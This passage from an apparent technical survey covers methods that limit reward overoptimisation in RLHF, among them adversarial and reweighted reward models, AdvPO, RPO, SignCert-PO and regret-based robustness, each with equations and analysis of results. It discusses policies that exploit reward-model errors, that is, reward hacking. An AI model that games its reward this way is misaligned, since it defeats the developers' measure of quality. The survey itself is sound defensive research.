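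A baseline without an adversary also did well. It adds preference pairs that match a real response with a response to a different prompt, which trains the reward model to score fluent answers to the wrong question low. Bukharin and colleagues call this baseline quite strong, though less stable than their method, and note that a developer could use both.

The search triples the GPU time for the whole procedure, from 224 to 672 hours. With more than about 1,000 adversarial examples, the final policy got worse, perhaps because the examples resemble one another and the reward model overfits to them. The search also misses any bad response that both reward models overrate, a weakness it shares with ensembles.

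### Reweighting the preference data

Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, worry about a different failure. A reward model may learn from one mixture of prompts and then have to judge another. Their adversary can neither write responses nor change labels. It can only make some comparisons count for more and others for less:

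$$\min_{r}\;\max_{\mathcal{D}':\,\mathrm{TV}(\mathcal{D}',\mathcal{D})\le\rho}\;-\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}'}\big[\log\sigma\big(r(x,y^w)-r(x,y^l)\big)\big].$$

This is distributionally robust optimisation with a fixed limit, $\rho$, on the distance between $\mathcal{D}$, the distribution of the preference data, and $\mathcal{D}'$, the adversary's version of it. The total variation distance (TV) is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability, so $\rho$ is the largest share of the total weight that the adversary may move.

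In practice the adversary works on one batch at a time. It takes weight from the pairs that the reward model already predicts well and gives it to the pair with the highest loss. For a batch of four pairs, the result looks like this:

| | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 | Pair 4 | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.5 | |
| Weights at $\rho = 0$ | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0.55 |
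| Weights at $\rho = 0.25$ | 0 | 25% | 25% | 50% | 0.90 |
| Weights at $\rho = 0.5$ | 0 | 0 | 25% | 75% | 1.23 |

A loss of 1.5 means that the reward model gives the preferred response only a 22% chance of winning. Pair 4 might be a kind of comparison that the model has not learned well, such as a mathematics problem in data made up mostly of conversation, or it might have the wrong label. The formula cannot distinguish these cases, so if the label is wrong, the adversary gives a mistake the most weight in training.

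Label errors could become a serious problem as $\rho$ grows. With $\rho = 1$, all the weight goes to the single pair with the highest loss, which may have a disputed label. The team trained with 16 pairs per batch on each processor. If people disputed a quarter of the labels, the rate that Coste and colleagues simulated, 99% of such batches would contain at least one disputed pair.

Mandal and colleagues trained reward models from Gemma-2B-it on 400,000 comparisons from the public Unified-Feedback collection. On held-out pairs from the same collection, accuracy was 76.5% with the ordinary loss, 76.9% at $\rho = 0.1$ and 76.4% at $\rho = 0.2$. Out of distribution, the accuracies in the same order were 83.3%, 83.3% and 82.4% on HHH-Alignment, a test of helpful, honest and harmless answers, and 72.7%, 73.6% and 72.9% on pairs from the conversation test MT-Bench. These are single runs and the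 differences are very small, so modest reweighting changed little either way.

The averages over five runs on RewardBench, which mixes several kinds of preference pair, are more informative. The ordinary loss gave 72.3% accuracy, and the best robust setting, $\rho = 0.2$, gave 72.9%, with standard errors of about half a point. Accuracy fell to 61.0% at $\rho = 0.4$ and to 46.4%, worse than guessing, at $\rho = 1$. The standard error also rose from 0.4 to 8.7 points, so the worst-case loss had made the reward model's quality depend heavily on the random seed. One run that Mandal and colleagues report in detail scored 73.4% at $\rho = 1$, and a developer who trained only that model would have thought the setting harmless.

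The next table shows where the two methods change accuracy on ordinary preference pairs. Each figure is the percentage-point change in RewardBench accuracy compared with ordinary training.

| Method | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial responses (8 billion parameters) | −1.1 | +2.9 | −0.3 | +1.3 | +0.7 |
| Reweighting, $\rho = 0.2$ (Gemma, 2 billion) | +0.6 | −2.5 | −0.1 | +4.6 | +0.6 |
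| Reweighting, $\rho = 0.2$ (Mistral, 7 billion) | 0.0 | −5.3 | +0.1 | +3.1 | −0.5 |

Training on adversarial responses slightly lowered accuracy on easy chat and raised it on Chat-Hard, whose response pairs are difficult to tell apart. This is consistent with a method that trains the reward model not to favour superficially appealing responses. But Bukharin and colleagues used RewardBench to choose which version of each reward model to keep, so these scores are not a fully independent test.

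Reweighting instead lowered accuracy on Chat-Hard with both networks. For Gemma, the evidence for this drop is stronger than the evidence for the gain on reasoning: the drop is more than three times its standard error, while the gain is about twice its standard error. In the detailed run, nearly all of the reasoning gain came from one set of mathematics problems, where accuracy rose from 47.7% to 61.7%. Accuracy on the coding problems barely changed. Mandal and colleagues say they do not know why a robust loss should help with reasoning.

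The method's convergence guarantee concerns how closely training minimises the worst-case loss, and it applies only to reward models that are linear in fixed features. The method also needs large batches, because the worst case within a small batch is a biased estimate of the worst case over the whole dataset. For a batch of $n$ pairs, the bias shrinks only at a rate of about $\sqrt{\log n / n}$.

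The team also trained policies with PPO, using the robust reward models and the same kind of reweighting. With Gemma, accuracy on held-out Unified-Feedback pairs stayed between 59.6% and 60.3% for every $\rho$, compared with 59.8% for standard PPO. On RewardBench, one run at $\rho = 0.1$ scored 52.3%, compared with 48.7% for standard PPO. A policy counts as correct on RewardBench if it gives the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one. This does not test the quality of the answers the policy would write, so the results provide little evidence about overoptimisation.

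Reweighting worked better when Mandal and colleagues skipped the reward model and trained the policy directly on preference pairs. Accuracy on held-out Unified-Feedback pairs rose steadily from 60.9% to 64.5% as $\rho$ went from 0 to 1. On MT-Bench, accuracy peaked at 64.4%, up from 61.1%. An improvement on data similar to the training set is odd for a method that gives up average performance to protect the worst case. Perhaps ordinary training had not converged, and giving more weight to the pairs the model got wrong sped up learning.

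Even a perfect solution to this objective would leave the reward model with little training on the responses that overoptimisation produces. These responses hardly appear in the preference data, and an adversary that only reweights existing pairs cannot add them.

### Two simpler changes

Both of the remaining methods do without an adversary. Hong and colleagues (2025) proposed batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation, which pulls the total of all the scores in a training batch towards zero. With $s_i$ for the sum of the two scores in pair $i$, and $m$ pairs in the batch, one can write the idea as

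$$\mathcal{L} + \eta\Big(\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m s_i\Big)^2.$$

With one pair per batch, this is the term Eisenstein and colleagues used to give their reward models a common zero. In a larger batch of $m$ pairs, positive and negative sums can cancel. If the $s_i$ have mean $\mu_s$ and variance $v$ across prompts, the expected penalty is $\mu_s^2 + v/m$ before multiplying by $\eta$. With 64 pairs per batch, the term penalises an offset shared by all prompts in full, but differences between prompts only a sixty-fourth as much. A reward model trained this way would have a stable overall level, but the pairwise version would still be safer for a developer who wanted to take the minimum over several reward models.

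In principle, the penalty need not interfere with learning from ordinary preference pairs, since subtracting $s_i/2$ from both scores brings their sum to zero without changing the ranking. A real network cannot adjust each prompt separately, however, so a large $\eta$ could still interfere. The penalty also does not directly correct a response that the reward model overrates. If gibberish scores three points more than a good answer, lowering both scores equally can satisfy the penalty while leaving the gibberish ranked higher.

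Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, leave the reward model as it is and add pessimism when best-of-n makes its choice. They train a small second network, the predictor $P$, to reproduce the reward model's internal representation $T$ of a response, using typical responses from the policy. The predictor does this well for familiar text and badly for unfamiliar text, so its error serves as a warning:

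$$\hat r_{\text{cautious}}(x,y) = \hat r(x,y) - \lambda\,\|P(x,y)-T(x,y)\|^2.$$

Best-of-n then returns the response with the highest cautious score. This uses one reward model instead of five, and calculating the penalty takes about as much compute as scoring the response once more.

The researchers sampled up to 512 answers per question from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and checked whether the chosen answer was correct. They trained the predictor only on GSM8K and also tested it on harder mathematics (MATH-500) and on a varied set of difficult tasks (BigBench-Hard).

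| Accuracy with 512 samples | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 71.5% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Reward model and penalty | 81.1% | 10.1% | 11.0% |
| Penalty only | 80.3% | 11.9% | 22.1% |

On GSM8K, accuracy with the reward model alone peaked at 79.3%, then fell to 71.5% as the number of samples grew. Adding the penalty raised the peak to 82.6% and removed most of the decline. Huang and colleagues had proposed a different remedy, limiting how far the selection overall may drift from the language model's usual answers. Yu and colleagues argue that this limit treats all unusual answers alike, and so rejects good ones along with misleading ones.

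Their own results suggest a similar problem. On the two harder tests, ignoring the reward model worked best, so the gains there came from choosing familiar-looking answers, not from a more accurate reward. Format may explain part of this. In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th. That answer also didn't state its result in the required form, which the predictor could detect without evaluating the arithmetic.

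The predictor's target made a large difference. When the predictor learned to copy a random network instead of the reward model's representation, GSM8K accuracy with 512 samples never rose above 74.9%. A full-sized predictor roughly halved the prediction error but led to slightly worse answers, probably because it also predicted unfamiliar text well.

The reward model's accuracy on preference pairs cannot change, since nobody retrains it, but the cautious score would lose accuracy wherever people prefer the more unusual of two responses. Such pairs are rare in tests with one right answer and a fixed format. Requests for jokes or poems would often produce them, and the penalty could then rule out the best response in the batch.

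## Letting the reward vary while the policy is trained

An adversary that improves the reward model before policy training cannot respond to what the policy later does. The alternative is to let the adversary choose a new reward function each time the policy changes. The two then play a max-min game:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{r\in\mathcal R}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\big].$$

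The adversary picks the reward function in the uncertainty set $\mathcal R$ that gives the current policy the lowest average reward. Training then updates the policy to increase its average reward under that function. This is the policy-level minimum from Yan and colleagues' objective, without the nominal term. But $\mathcal R$ holds infinitely many reward functions instead of five, so its shape matters as well as its size.

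For example, suppose the reward is a weighted sum of two features of a response, thoroughness and politeness, each measured relative to a reference answer. The estimated weight of each feature is 1. Response A scores 2 on thoroughness and 0 on politeness, while response B scores 0 on thoroughness and 1.5 on politeness. The table gives the lowest average reward for three policies, ignoring the KL penalty.

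| Uncertainty set | Always A | Always B | Half A, half B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated weights only | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.75 |
| Circle: weights may move 0.5 in any direction | 1.0 | 0.75 | 1.13 |
| Ellipse: up to 0.8 for thoroughness, 0.1 for politeness | 0.4 | 1.35 | 0.95 |

With the estimated weights, the best policy always gives A. With the circle, it mixes the two responses, because no single error in the weights is the worst case for both. With the ellipse, it gives B about 95% of the time. The estimates are the same in all three rows, so the policies differ only because of the choice of set.

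### An ellipsoid from the last layer

*Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Ton et al., 2024) builds such an ellipse from a single reward model. A reward model represents the prompt and response as a list of numbers, the embedding $e(x,y)$, which its last layer turns into a score $\hat\phi^\top e(x,y)$. The paper's method, AdvPO, treats the embedding as reliable and the weights $\hat\phi$ as uncertain, since the weights depend entirely on the preference data.

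They summarise the training data in a matrix,

$$M=\lambda I+\sum_{i}\;\sum_{y\in\{y_i^w,\,y_i^l\}} e(x_i,y)\,e(x_i,y)^\top,$$

where $\lambda$ is a small constant that makes $M$ invertible. The uncertainty of a score is then

$$b\,\sqrt{e(x,y)^\top M^{-1}e(x,y)}.$$

Like the uncertainty of the Bayesian linear head in *RewardUQ*, this is large in directions that the training data hardly covered. A developer can calculate $M^{-1}$ once and reuse it, so the estimate adds little to the cost of scoring a response. The corresponding uncertainty set holds all weights $\phi$ with

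$$(\phi-\hat\phi)^\top M(\phi-\hat\phi)\le b^2,$$

an ellipsoid whose longest axes lie where data are scarce.

$M$ sums over individual responses, although preference data only show how two responses compare. If both responses in every training pair are formal, $M$ is large in the formality direction and the method treats the weight on formality as well known, even though the comparisons provide no information about it. The Bayesian linear head avoids this problem by using the difference between the two embeddings in each pair.

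The inner minimum has an exact solution. Let $g$ be the average embedding of the policy's responses minus the average embedding of a set of reference responses. The adversary wants the lowest value of $g^\top\phi$ inside the ellipsoid. A Lagrange multiplier for the boundary gives

$$\phi_{\text{worst}}=\hat\phi-\frac{b}{\sqrt{g^\top M^{-1}g}}\,M^{-1}g,\qquad g^\top\phi_{\text{worst}}=g^\top\hat\phi-b\,\sqrt{g^\top M^{-1}g}.$$

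Training therefore needs no separate adversary network. At each step, the method calculates $g$ from the current responses, sets the reward weights to $\phi_{\text{worst}}$, and rewards each response with $\phi_{\text{worst}}^\top e(x,y)$.

### Why judging the whole policy is less cautious

UWO and similar methods penalise every response for its own uncertainty. AdvPO penalises only the uncertainty of the average. Zhang and colleagues prove that this is never more cautious, because the length of an average vector cannot exceed the average length. With $g_{x,y}$ for one response's embedding relative to the reference, and $\|v\|_{M^{-1}}=\sqrt{v^\top M^{-1}v}$,

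$$b\,\big\|\mathbb{E}[g_{x,y}]\big\|_{M^{-1}}\;\le\; b\,\mathbb{E}\big[\|g_{x,y}\|_{M^{-1}}\big].$$

In the circle example, applying separate penalties gives the mixed policy a value of 0.88, the average of 1.0 and 0.75. Judging the policy as a whole gives 1.13. Separate penalties give a lower value because they combine the worst weight on thoroughness with the worst weight on politeness, and no single reward function in the set has both weights.

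The cancellation also happens across prompts. If a doubtful feature is unusually strong in answers about medicine and unusually weak in answers about cooking, it may add nothing to $g$, and AdvPO would then not penalise it. This is acceptable if the aim is a high average, $J(\pi)$, but it does not protect the quality of the worst individual answers.

### Tests on dialogue and summaries

Zhang and colleagues used two public datasets: Anthropic HH, with 170,000 conversations between a person and an assistant, and TL;DR, with summaries of Reddit posts. In a gold-reward test, they labelled the data with a 13-billion-parameter model and flipped 30% of the labels. They trained 7-billion-parameter policies for 1,500 steps without a KL penalty, using a reward model of the same size. On both datasets, the gold reward rose and then fell under ordinary PPO but stayed high under AdvPO, which also kept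 the policy close to its starting point. The last-layer uncertainty grew with the gap between proxy and gold reward. On TL;DR, disagreement among three 3-billion-parameter reward models did not grow steadily with that gap.

They then trained on human preferences, with a KL coefficient of 0.05. GPT-4 compared the final policies' responses to 200 prompts from HH and 100 from TL;DR. It judged each pair twice, with the order swapped, and three people voted whenever the two verdicts differed or GPT-4 judged the pair a tie.

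| AdvPO against | HH: win / tie / loss (%) | TL;DR: win / tie / loss (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 31.0 / 49.0 / 20.0 | 75 / 7 / 18 |
| PPO with reference responses | 35.5 / 39.5 / 25.0 | 55 / 6 / 39 |
| Same uncertainty, penalised per response | 36.0 / 39.5 / 24.5 | 67 / 3 / 30 |
| Three 3-billion-parameter reward models | 43.0 / 26.5 / 30.5 | 77 / 3 / 20 |
| Five LoRA reward models | 65.5 / 15.5 / 19.0 | 84 / 0 / 16 |
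| AdvPO without reference responses | 36.5 / 33.0 / 30.5 | 74 / 9 / 17 |

AdvPO won every comparison, but much of its lead on TL;DR seems to come from the reference responses, which are good existing answers to the same prompts. The method subtracts their score from the policy's. When ordinary PPO also used them, AdvPO's lead fell from 57 points to 16, with a standard error of about 10. Without them, AdvPO lost to the full method by 57 points, as ordinary PPO did. The per-response penalty lost to the full method by only 37 points, and it beat ordinary PPO by 50% to 30% in a direct comparison. These results therefore do not show that judging the whole policy works better than penalising each response. Showing that would require a direct comparison in which both methods used reference responses or neither did.

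The choice of final model also favoured AdvPO. For PPO, the researchers kept the version with the highest reward on validation prompts. For AdvPO, they also required that its uncertainty had not kept rising, a rule that might have helped PPO too. They did, however, take some care to avoid slower learning, a problem that could explain part of Yan and colleagues' results. Subtracting a penalty shrinks the rewards, so they scaled the adjusted rewards back up to the original average size, though this does not guarantee the same spread between good and bad responses.

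The radius $b$ is hard to choose. If it is too small, the true weights may lie outside the ellipsoid, and if it is too large, the policy learns little. In theory, the developer chooses how probable it should be that the ellipsoid contains the true weights, and calculates $b$ from that. In practice, Zhang and colleagues tried four values of $b^2$ (1, 5, 10 and 15) and kept the one that gave a high validation reward and steady uncertainty, so the probability that their ellipsoid contains the true weights is unknown.

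### From an adversary to a supervised loss

An uncertainty set does not need a sharp boundary. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, let the adversary choose any reward function in a broad class but make it pay for contradicting the preference data:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{r}\;\Big\{\eta\,\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)-r(x,y_0)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\big]+\mathcal L(r)\Big\}.$$

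Here $y$ comes from the policy, $y_0$ comes from a baseline such as the preferred responses in the data, and $\mathcal L(r)$ is the Bradley–Terry loss. The adversary stays close to the reward function that best fits the data when $\eta$ is small, and moves further from it to lower the policy's reward as $\eta$ grows. Four steps remove both the adversary and the reward model from this game, which looks harder to solve than ordinary RLHF.

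1. Exchange the maximum and the minimum, so that the adversary moves first. (Pessimistic reward fine-tuning starts from a similar problem, with best-of-n policies and no KL penalty.)
2. Solve for the policy. For a fixed $r$, the best policy is the exponential formula, $\pi_r=\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}/Z_r(x)$, where $Z_r(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Its reward minus the KL penalty is $\beta\log Z_r(x)$.
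3. Turn the formula around to express the reward through the policy:
$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z_r(x).$$
4. Substitute this into the objective. The terms in $Z_r$ cancel in the baseline's reward, and they cancel in the Bradley–Terry loss because only differences between scores enter it.

What remains is a single loss for the policy:

$$\min_{\pi}\;\eta\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log\pi(y_0\mid x)\big]\;-\;\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^l\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

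The first term is the supervised fine-tuning loss, which makes the baseline responses more likely. The second is the loss of direct preference optimisation (DPO), a widely used method that trains a policy on preference pairs without a reward model. Liu and colleagues call the combination regularised preference optimisation (RPO). Other researchers had already added a supervised loss to preference training, and the derivation gives a reason why adding one might limit overoptimisation.

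For example, suppose responses a, b and c have true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, and the reference policy gives them 45%, 45% and 10% of the time. The data contain one comparison, in which a is preferred to b. The DPO loss is lowest when the policy never gives b, however it divides the remaining probability between a and c, so the policy could give c, the worst response, half the time. When the supervised loss on a is added, the total loss is lowest when the policy always gives a.

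### Assumptions and results for RPO

The exchange in step 1 is valid only if the class of reward functions meets two conditions. The class must be compact, which roughly means closed and bounded. It must also behave like a convex set, meaning that for any two reward functions in the class, some third one in the class does at least as well in the objective as a weighted average of the two, whatever the policy. Linear reward functions on fixed features meet the convexity condition, but the functions that a neural network of fixed size can represent may not.

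Liu and colleagues also bound how far the resulting policy can fall short of any competing policy $\pi$. They assume that the true reward belongs to the class and lies between 0 and some limit $R$, and that the data cover the competitor's responses. With $N$ comparisons, the shortfall is at most

$$\frac{\sqrt6\,(1+e^R)^2\,(C^2+1)\,\iota+4\,\mathbb{E}_x[\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})]}{4\sqrt N},$$

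where $C$ measures how poorly the data cover the competitor and $\iota$ grows with the size of the class and the required confidence. The bound shrinks as data accumulate, but it is far too loose to guide a developer. With $R=5$, 60,000 comparisons and 95% confidence, it exceeds 90 points even at $C=0$, although no two policies can differ by more than 5.

The experiments compared RPO with DPO on two language models of about 7 billion parameters, one based on Mistral and one on Gemma. GPT-4 judged responses to 150 held-out prompts for each model. MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2.0 are public tests of chat quality that also use GPT-4 as judge.

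| | DPO, Mistral | RPO, Mistral | DPO, Gemma | RPO, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct comparison | 44.0% | 56.0% | 46.0% | 54.0% |
| MT-Bench (out of 10) | 7.28 | 7.38 | 7.69 | 7.92 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, corrected for length | 21.2% | 23.3% | 15.4% | 15.5% |

RPO did better in every row, but the differences are small. With 150 prompts, a win rate has a standard error of about 4 points, so neither direct comparison is clearly different from 50%.

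As evidence that RPO overoptimises less than DPO, Liu and colleagues show that it kept the preferred responses in the training data at a higher probability. The supervised loss directly raises that probability, so the result confirms that the loss works but does not test whether the policy's own answers stopped getting worse. Plotting gold reward over training would be a better test.

### Checking whether an update would reverse

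An error in the reward model matters most when it changes what the policy learns. In GRPO, training makes a response more likely if its advantage (its score minus the group average) is positive, and less likely if it is negative. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) ask how much the reward model would have to change to flip the advantage's sign.

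Like AdvPO, their method (SignCert-PO) lets only the last-layer weights vary. If the weights change by $\delta$, the advantage $A_j$ of response $j$ changes by $\delta^\top(h_j-\bar h)$, where $h_j$ is the response's embedding and $\bar h$ is the group's average. The smallest change that can reverse the sign therefore has length

$$\Delta_j=\frac{|A_j|}{\|h_j-\bar h\|}.$$

A response has a small $\Delta_j$ if its score is close to average or if its embedding is unusual. The method lets the adversary change the weights by up to $\epsilon$, separately for each response, and trains on the advantage that remains:

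$$\tilde A_j=\Big(1-\frac{\epsilon}{\Delta_j}\Big)A_j.$$

Here is an example with four responses and $\epsilon=0.3$:

| Response | Advantage | Distance from average embedding | $\Delta_j$ | Adjusted advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 2.0 | 8 | 0.25 | −0.4 |
| D | 1.0 | 3 | 0.33 | 0.1 |
| E | −0.5 | 5 | 0.10 | 1.0 |
| F | −2.5 | 3 | 0.83 | −1.6 |

C has the highest score but an unusual embedding, so training now discourages it. A developer would want this if C exploits an error in the reward model. But E, which scores below average, now receives the strongest encouragement in the group. For responses with a negative advantage, the adversary chooses the weights that make them look better, so the method limits reliance on the reward model rather than always assuming a lower reward. If E is unusual because it is gibberish, encouraging it does harm. Reversing an update helps only when the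 original sign is wrong more often than right.

Ono and colleagues set $\epsilon$ to a quantile of the $\Delta_j$ values in each batch. At the 40% quantile, the method reverses the updates for 40% of responses, and it would do so even if the reward model were perfect. The set is a ball rather than an ellipsoid, so it doesn't account for which directions the preference data covered. But the method doesn't need those data, which a developer using someone else's reward model may not have. Each step takes about as long as in ordinary training. In one test, a step took 7.5 seconds, compared with 10.9 for AdvPO.

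Ono and colleagues argue that an adversary who must pick one reward function for the whole policy, as in AdvPO, cannot separate reliable scores from unreliable ones. AdvPO's correction points in a single direction in embedding space, so its size for each response depends on how far the embedding lies in that direction, not on whether the response's own ranking is secure. Ono and colleagues acknowledge that giving each response its own adversary is more conservative. AdvPO was designed to avoid this caution, so the two papers reach different conclusions about whether it helps.

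### How sign robustness compared with earlier methods

Ono and colleagues ran all their main experiments on language models, using TL;DR and AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions. The policies had 1 to 3 billion parameters, and each was trained with a reward model of the same size. The gold judge was an 8-billion-parameter reward model for the two smallest policies on TL;DR, and GPT-4.1 Nano for larger policies. The table gives the percentage of prompts on which the gold judge preferred the final policy's response to the dataset's reference response.

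| Method | TL;DR, Pythia 1B | TL;DR, Qwen 1.5B | TL;DR, Pythia 2.8B | TL;DR, Qwen 3B | AlpacaFarm, Qwen 1.5B | AlpacaFarm, Qwen 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 15.7 | 27.3 | 25.2 | 35.6 | 37.8 | 47.9 |
| Dr.GRPO | 21.0 | 66.9 | 63.6 | 89.9 | 26.9 | 42.3 |
| UWO | 6.1 | 59.6 | 38.1 | 81.8 | 38.3 | 46.9 |
| BSPO | 40.4 | 78.3 | 50.0 | 63.1 | 31.3 | 43.8 |
| AdvPO | 47.0 | 58.1 | 69.1 | 90.0 | 36.0 | 48.6 |
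| SignCert-PO | 60.0 | 66.0 | 72.0 | 91.2 | 48.6 | 50.8 |

SignCert-PO builds on Dr.GRPO, a variant of GRPO. Behaviour-supported policy optimisation (BSPO) keeps the policy to responses that its starting model could plausibly have written.

SignCert-PO came first in five of six settings, with clear leads for Pythia 1B and for Qwen 1.5B on AlpacaFarm. In the other three of those five, its lead was no larger than the variation between runs. For Qwen 1.5B on TL;DR, it was no better than Dr.GRPO, and BSPO beat both by more than 11 points. UWO with three smaller reward models left Pythia 1B worse than before training, and using full-sized reward models did not help (5.9%). Coste and colleagues had found that the same rule clearly helped under PPO, so the rule's value depends heavily on the setting.

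For Pythia 1B, most of SignCert-PO's benefit was a smaller decline late in training. Dr.GRPO reached 55.8% at its best point and ended at 21.0%, while SignCert-PO reached 62.1% and ended at 60.0%. The gap was 39 points at the end of training but about 6 points between the two peaks, so a developer who could stop Dr.GRPO at its peak would lose much less by using it. With a KL coefficient of 0.001, the gold reward collapsed under both methods, so SignCert-PO still needs a KL penalty.

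The team chose each method's settings by gold win rate on the evaluation prompts, which a developer without a gold judge could not do. But the ranking also held when Gemma-3-27B, an unrelated language model, compared the Pythia 1B summaries. SignCert-PO won 43.7% of the time, AdvPO 25.1% and Dr.GRPO 13.3%.

### All rewards with a given correlation

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, define the uncertainty set as every reward function whose correlation with the proxy, measured over the reference policy's behaviour, equals a chosen number $\rho$. A correlation of 1 means the proxy is exactly right on that behaviour, up to scale, and 0 means it is useless there. The definition does not refer to the reward model's weights.

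The solution is easiest to see after rescaling all rewards to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy. Every reward function in the set then has the form

$$r=\rho\,\hat r+\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\;u,$$

where $\hat r$ is the proxy and $u$ is any function with the same mean and standard deviation that is uncorrelated with $\hat r$. The adversary controls only $u$ and makes it low wherever the policy has increased the probability. The worst-case reward is

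$$\rho\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat r]-\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})-\mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat r]^2}.$$

The $\chi^2$ divergence is the average of $(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}-1)^2$ over the reference policy's responses, and it grows much faster than KL divergence when a rare response becomes common. Suppose the reference policy gives a response 1% of the time, and its proxy reward is three standard deviations above the mean. A policy that always gives this response has a $\chi^2$ divergence of 99. With $\rho=0.4$, its worst-case reward is about −7.5 standard deviations.

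Small changes to the policy can be safe. If the new policy is $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,(1+c\,\hat r)$, the second square root is zero and the policy gains exactly $\rho c$ under every reward function in the set. Probabilities cannot be negative, so if the lowest proxy score is −2.5, $c$ can be at most 0.4. With $\rho=0.4$, the guaranteed gain is then at most 0.16 standard deviations.

The baseline was occupancy-regularised policy optimisation (ORPO), an earlier method that also assumes a correlated proxy. With rewards on the same scale, it maximises

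$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat r]-\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}.$$

ORPO penalises every departure from the reference policy. The max-min rule does not penalise changes proportional to the proxy score, but it penalises other changes more strongly than ORPO does, relative to the proxy reward, by a factor of 2.5 at $\rho=0.4$.

Only one of the five test environments involved language models. It used a 70-million-parameter model as the proxy reward and an 8-billion-parameter model as the true reward, with $\rho=0.4$. The other four were simulations of traffic control ($\rho=0.3$), pandemic policy (0.7), blood glucose control (0.9) and watering tomatoes in a grid world (0.4). The researchers trained policies with five random seeds in each.

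Liu, Sun and Zheng report that the max-min policy had a higher worst-case reward than ORPO and stayed competitive on the true reward. In the language-model test, it also had a higher worst-case reward than an ensemble of reward models, which improved the true reward only slightly. A method should do well on the quantity it optimises, so the worst-case figures are weak evidence of better answers. The worst-case calculation also left out, and counted separately, episodes in which a policy did something the reference policy never does. The adversary can set the reward for such behaviour arbitrarily low.

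They also claim better stability, meaning lower variance. For the traffic and pandemic simulations, they scored each policy under 1,000 reward functions drawn from a version of the set. The variance measures how much a policy's average reward depends on which reward function is correct, not how much results vary between training runs or between answers. They did not measure this variance for a language model.

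### What the guarantees require

All four methods protect the policy only against reward functions that the adversary is allowed to consider. AdvPO's guarantee requires the true reward to be nearly linear in the embedding, with weights inside the ellipsoid. If the embedding does not record whether a citation is real, no choice of weights can penalise invented citations. RPO's guarantee requires the true reward to belong to the class over which the adversary minimises. SignCert-PO guarantees only that no small change to the reward model's last layer reverses the updates it keeps, so it does not cover errors elsewhere in the model. The correlated-proxy bound holds only if $\rho$ is set correctly and the policy never does anything the reference policy would not.

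The guarantee can fail when the true reward lies outside the set. In the example with thoroughness and politeness, the half-and-half policy has a guaranteed reward of 1.13 with the circle of radius 0.5. If the apparent thoroughness is really padding, and its true weight is −1 instead of 1, the policy's true reward is −0.25, worse than giving the reference answer. A circle of radius 2 would include the true weights, but every mixture of A and B would then have a negative worst case, so the best policy would be to keep giving the reference answer and learn nothing from the proxy.

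Preference data can narrow the set of reward functions by ruling out those that fit badly, but they cannot show that the true reward is in the set, because they cover few of the responses that training will produce. The method relies on the set containing the true reward whether the adversary minimises reward or maximises regret. A developer can test this assumption by having people judge some of the policy's new responses during training, and can enlarge the set if the true quality falls below the supposed worst case.

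## Worst-case regret as a less cautious target

A policy trained to maximise its worst-case reward can ignore much of what the reward model has learned. With a large enough uncertainty set, it may give mediocre responses as often as good ones. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, propose judging a policy by its worst-case regret instead. For each plausible reward function, they compare the policy with the best policy under that function, and they train the policy to minimise the largest gap. A reward function that makes every response equally bad then adds no regret, because no other policy would have done better.

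The idea of minimising worst-case regret comes from operations research. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization* (2025) had already used it because ordinary DRO can be too conservative. Worst-case regret is usually much harder to optimise than worst-case reward, but Wang and colleagues found a short exact solution for a single prompt.

### Two objectives for one prompt

A prompt has $n$ possible responses. Response $i$ has proxy reward $\hat r_i$, and the policy gives it with probability $\pi_i$. The adversary may change each reward by $\Delta_i$, as long as the absolute changes sum to at most $\delta$.

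Wang and colleagues derive this set from a more general one. Since people disagree about responses, they start with a probability distribution over reward functions and let the adversary pick any distribution within a Wasserstein distance $\delta$ of the reward model. This distance is, roughly, the smallest average change in rewards that turns one distribution into another. A policy's average reward depends only on the mean of the distribution, so the set reduces to the limit on $\sum_i|\Delta_i|$. The method therefore treats a response that half of users love and half hate the same as one that everyone finds average.

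The worst-value rule, which is standard DRO, solves

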